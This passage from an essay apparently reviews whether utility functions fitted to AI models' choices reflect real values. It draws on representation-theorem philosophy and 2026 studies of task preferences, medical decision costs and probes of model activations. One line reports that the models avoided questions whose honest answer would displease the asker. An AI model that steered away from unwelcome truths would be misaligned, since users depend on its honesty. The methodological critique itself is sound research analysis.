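Even with sensible limits on outcomes, a utility function that fits may not describe what the system values. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, make this argument about people. A representation theorem typically proves that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, there is one probability function and essentially one utility function under which the person always prefers the option with the highest expected utility. Afriat's theorem does something similar for purchases, though it doesn't pick out a single utility function. Meacham and Weisberg point out that representing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic wouldn't make it a human teller.

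Their main example is Sherlock Holmes. Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes a certain action would do it, but he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem still assigns him the beliefs and desires he had before the injury, which he no longer has.

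One reply is that this couldn't happen, because beliefs and desires are whatever explains a person's choices. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this is an extra assumption, and they consider several versions of it. If the assumption is that people's choices actually reveal their utilities, the evidence is against it, because people regularly violate the theorem's conditions. For example, many people will cross town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. If the assumption is only that the theorem is roughly right about people, other theories of choice predict their behaviour better.

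A more cautious version applies only to someone whose preferences meet the conditions. Meacham and Weisberg object that we have never encountered such a person and have no idea how their mind would work. Such a person might have no numerical beliefs or desires and follow some other rule that produces the same preferences. This objection matters for an AI system that passes a demanding test, because the cautious version is the one that would apply to it. The system's choices may meet the conditions much better than people's do, but its inner workings are much less familiar, so a pass is a weak basis for assuming that it chooses by comparing utilities.

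We can also define a utility function as whatever fits the choices. Cozic and Hill (2015), in *Representation theorems and the semantics of decision-theoretic concepts*, assess the idea that the theorems supply such definitions. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, explains that standard decision theory starts from preferences and constructs probabilities and utilities from them. On that view, the theorem can't be wrong about Holmes's utilities, because having a utility function is just being representable by one. Meacham and Weisberg call this a "hollow victory", because the defined quantity need not have anything to do with wanting in the ordinary sense. For AI systems, the definition is harmless as long as nobody uses it to conclude that the model wants the outcomes with high numbers.

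A further difficulty is that different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same choice under uncertainty. A doctor who treats a patient might think that illness is 50% likely and that missing it is slightly worse than a false alarm, or that illness is only 10% likely but missing it is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Elliott argues in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* that choices radically underdetermine beliefs and desires. *Realism and representations in decision theory* builds on Lyle Zynda's observation that if someone's preferences fit expected utility with ordinary probabilities, they also fit some other rule with beliefs that aren't probabilities.

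Forced choice can even make a system appear to have preferences it lacks. Completeness requires a chooser to have a view on every pair of options, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that it holds automatically if preference just means choice. Suppose a system ranks pets against pets and trips against trips, but has no view on how pets compare with trips. If it always picks the pet when forced to choose between the two, its choices fit a single ranking of everything, and no number of forced choices will reveal that the view is missing.

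A fitted utility function can still be useful. If we think of the bank machine as a tireless employee, we correctly predict that it will hand out cash at three in the morning, but we go wrong if we try to predict what it would do if a rival bank offered it a better job. We can likewise check whether a utility function fitted to an AI system's choices still predicts its behaviour when it faces a different kind of choice.

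### Choosing a task and then doing it

Most of the studies described so far asked models about hypothetical outcomes. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, in nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. A tenth category, called "leisure", contained questions designed to elicit the kind of essay that models write when free to choose the topic. Nearly every model favored the leisure questions most, often by a wide margin. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the asker. The size of this effect implies that, other things being equal, the models would choose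 such a question in only about one comparison in seven.

The researchers divided the 200 questions into 20 groups of ten, with one question from each category, and asked each model about all 45 pairs in every group. That gives 2,400 triads. Random choices would make about 600 of them cyclic, with a standard deviation of about 21, so the test is very powerful against random choice. It also detects a model that always picks the first option, because each pair appeared once, with its options in random order.

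An option's position did affect the answers. On a set of work tasks from different occupations, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues removed this effect when they estimated how strongly each model preferred each task, but not when they counted cycles. They argue that a model is incoherent whether its cycles come from position or from inconsistent values, which amounts to treating position as irrelevant to the outcome.

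More capable models had fewer cycles on the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Excluding models with strong position biases weakened this only slightly, to −0.60. On the work tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was −0.25 and not statistically significant, so much of the apparent improvement there may be due to more capable models having weaker position biases.

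The test can't detect incoherence between groups, because the models never compared questions from different groups. A model could use a different principle to rank the questions in each group and still pass. This is unlikely, because the models favoured the same categories across groups, but the cycle count can't rule it out.

Another experiment offered the models a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This is good evidence that the models respond to what the task is, because a system that chose at random, or always chose the shorter version to write less, would show no difference between the two kinds of task. But it is no evidence of coherence, because the comparisons run from 5 items against 10 up to 80 against 160 and never form a loop,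 so any set of preferences between the lengths would fit a utility function.

Making the models do the tasks they choose gives their choices a consequence, but it doesn't increase the test's power, because a model choosing at random would also have to do whichever task it picked. The preference for leisure questions is more informative, since what models write when left alone predicted what they chose in a different setting. A system with stable values would behave like this, but so would one that picks whichever question most resembles the text it produces most readily. That system would score every question by this resemblance, so its choices would rarely form a cycle. We could tell the two apart by rewriting the leisure questions in an unfamiliar style and the others in the models' usual style.

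A system that values an outcome should also be willing to work for it. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the study in which models passed the transitivity checks. According to Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman used the models' preferences as incentives to perform better and found no reliable effect. The models may already have been doing their best, or may not have believed the offer. But a preference that affects only a model's answers to questions about preferences isn't playing much of the role of a utility function.

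### Medical decisions and their implied costs

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) deal with the doctor's problem by asking models for their beliefs separately from their decisions. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout simplified cases from four areas of medicine. In one conversation a model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers then found the penalties for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that best explained the decisions.

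The table shows the percentage of decisions that were optimal given the model's own probabilities and three sets of costs. For the last column, the researchers included the model's earlier probability estimate in the question about the decision and fitted the costs again.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own estimate in the question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
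| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The fitted costs describe the decisions much better than the models' own accounts do. But a system that doesn't weigh costs could also get scores like those in the middle column. If it deferred at random in 75% of cases, the best-fitting cost of deferral would be very low, and the system would score about 75%. Yamin and colleagues report that some models almost always deferred in some settings, so each score should be compared with how often the model gave its most common answer.

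The near-perfect scores in the last column also have a simpler explanation. Deferring is best when the probability of illness $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{c_{\text{defer}}}{c_{FN}} < p < 1 - \frac{c_{\text{defer}}}{c_{FP}},$$

where $c_{FN}$ and $c_{FP}$ are the costs of a false negative and a false positive. So a system that rules out illness below 20%, diagnoses it above 80% and defers in between acts exactly as if either mistake were five times as costly as a deferral. It would score 100% without weighing any mistakes, just by comparing a number in the question with two cut-offs.

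Showing the model its own estimate also changed the fitted costs substantially. If the model had fixed costs and was already using that estimate, seeing it written down would have given it no reason to decide differently. This is evidence against a settled utility function that the model combines with its beliefs, although the model may not have formed an estimate until someone asked for one.

Yamin and colleagues then told the models to adopt particular costs. They used the fitted costs to predict how much this would improve the decisions, assuming that each model kept its beliefs and adopted the new costs exactly. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56. If instructions changed the decisions haphazardly, we would expect a correlation near zero. But a system that deferred less whenever costs were mentioned would also improve most where deferral had a high cost, so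 it could produce a positive correlation without adopting the costs it was given.

The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers used costs fitted to the decisions the models made after the instruction. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prediction then relies on the same decisions it is meant to explain. In a similar experiment, the researchers supplied accurate probabilities instead of new costs. If the models had adopted these probabilities and kept their costs, the predicted improvements should have matched the actual ones, but the correlation was −0.26. The fitted costs therefore don't carry over reliably from one version of the question to another, as a utility function should. Yamin and colleagues say that their method describes behaviour, not the mechanism behind it.

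### Free answers and internal states

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether utilities estimated from a model's forced choices could predict its answers to open questions, such as which painting it would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

A system that answered at random would pick the option with the highest estimated utility 20% of the time with five possible answers, and less often with more. A system with a utility function might also miss the top option fairly often when several were close. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that the utilities predict something beyond the forced choices. But a system that always named the most famous painting would do even better, because fame would decide both its forced choices and its answers in this test. A harder test would use sets of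 options in which the best-known one has a low estimated utility.

The researchers also checked whether a model's utility for a gamble matched the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap shrank as models became more capable. A system that judged each gamble by its best prize would have shown a large gap, so we learn more about how the models value gambles from this result than from a count of cycles. In another experiment, capable models' utilities for intermediate situations fitted their utilities for the outcomes those situations were likely to lead to. The fit disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. If a system had rated each situation only by how pleasant it sounded, its utilities would not be expected to fit the realistic probabilities better.

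Linear probes provide the only evidence here about what happens inside the models. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, trained to estimate some quantity. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to estimate the average and variance of each outcome's utility from the activations for that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the choices.

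If a model had answered at random, its fitted utilities would have been noise, and a probe could not have predicted new answers. But a probe can fit the utilities it was trained on even if they are arbitrary, because a large model's activations contain thousands of numbers, and a weighted sum of them can usually reproduce any 500 utilities exactly. A utility function that merely lists the system's choices has the same problem, and the remedy is to test the probe on outcomes left out of its training. Training a second probe on shuffled utilities would show how much of the accuracy comes from the probe's flexibility.

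If a probe passes those checks, the activations contain information about the utilities, but the model may not use that information to choose. The alphabetical chooser would probably pass too, because a model's activations are likely to carry information about how a description is spelled. A model might also represent how pleasant most people would find an outcome because that helps it predict text, but choose on some other basis that happens to favor the same outcomes.

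Changing the activations would test more directly whether the model holds a utility function. Researchers could shift the activations for "a pet parrot" in the direction that the probe associates with higher utility and see whether the model chose the parrot more often, in open answers as well as forced choices. For this to count as evidence, shifts of the same size in random directions would need to have much less effect. If shifting along the probe's direction didn't change the choices, the probe would have detected something the model represents about the parrot but doesn't use when it chooses.
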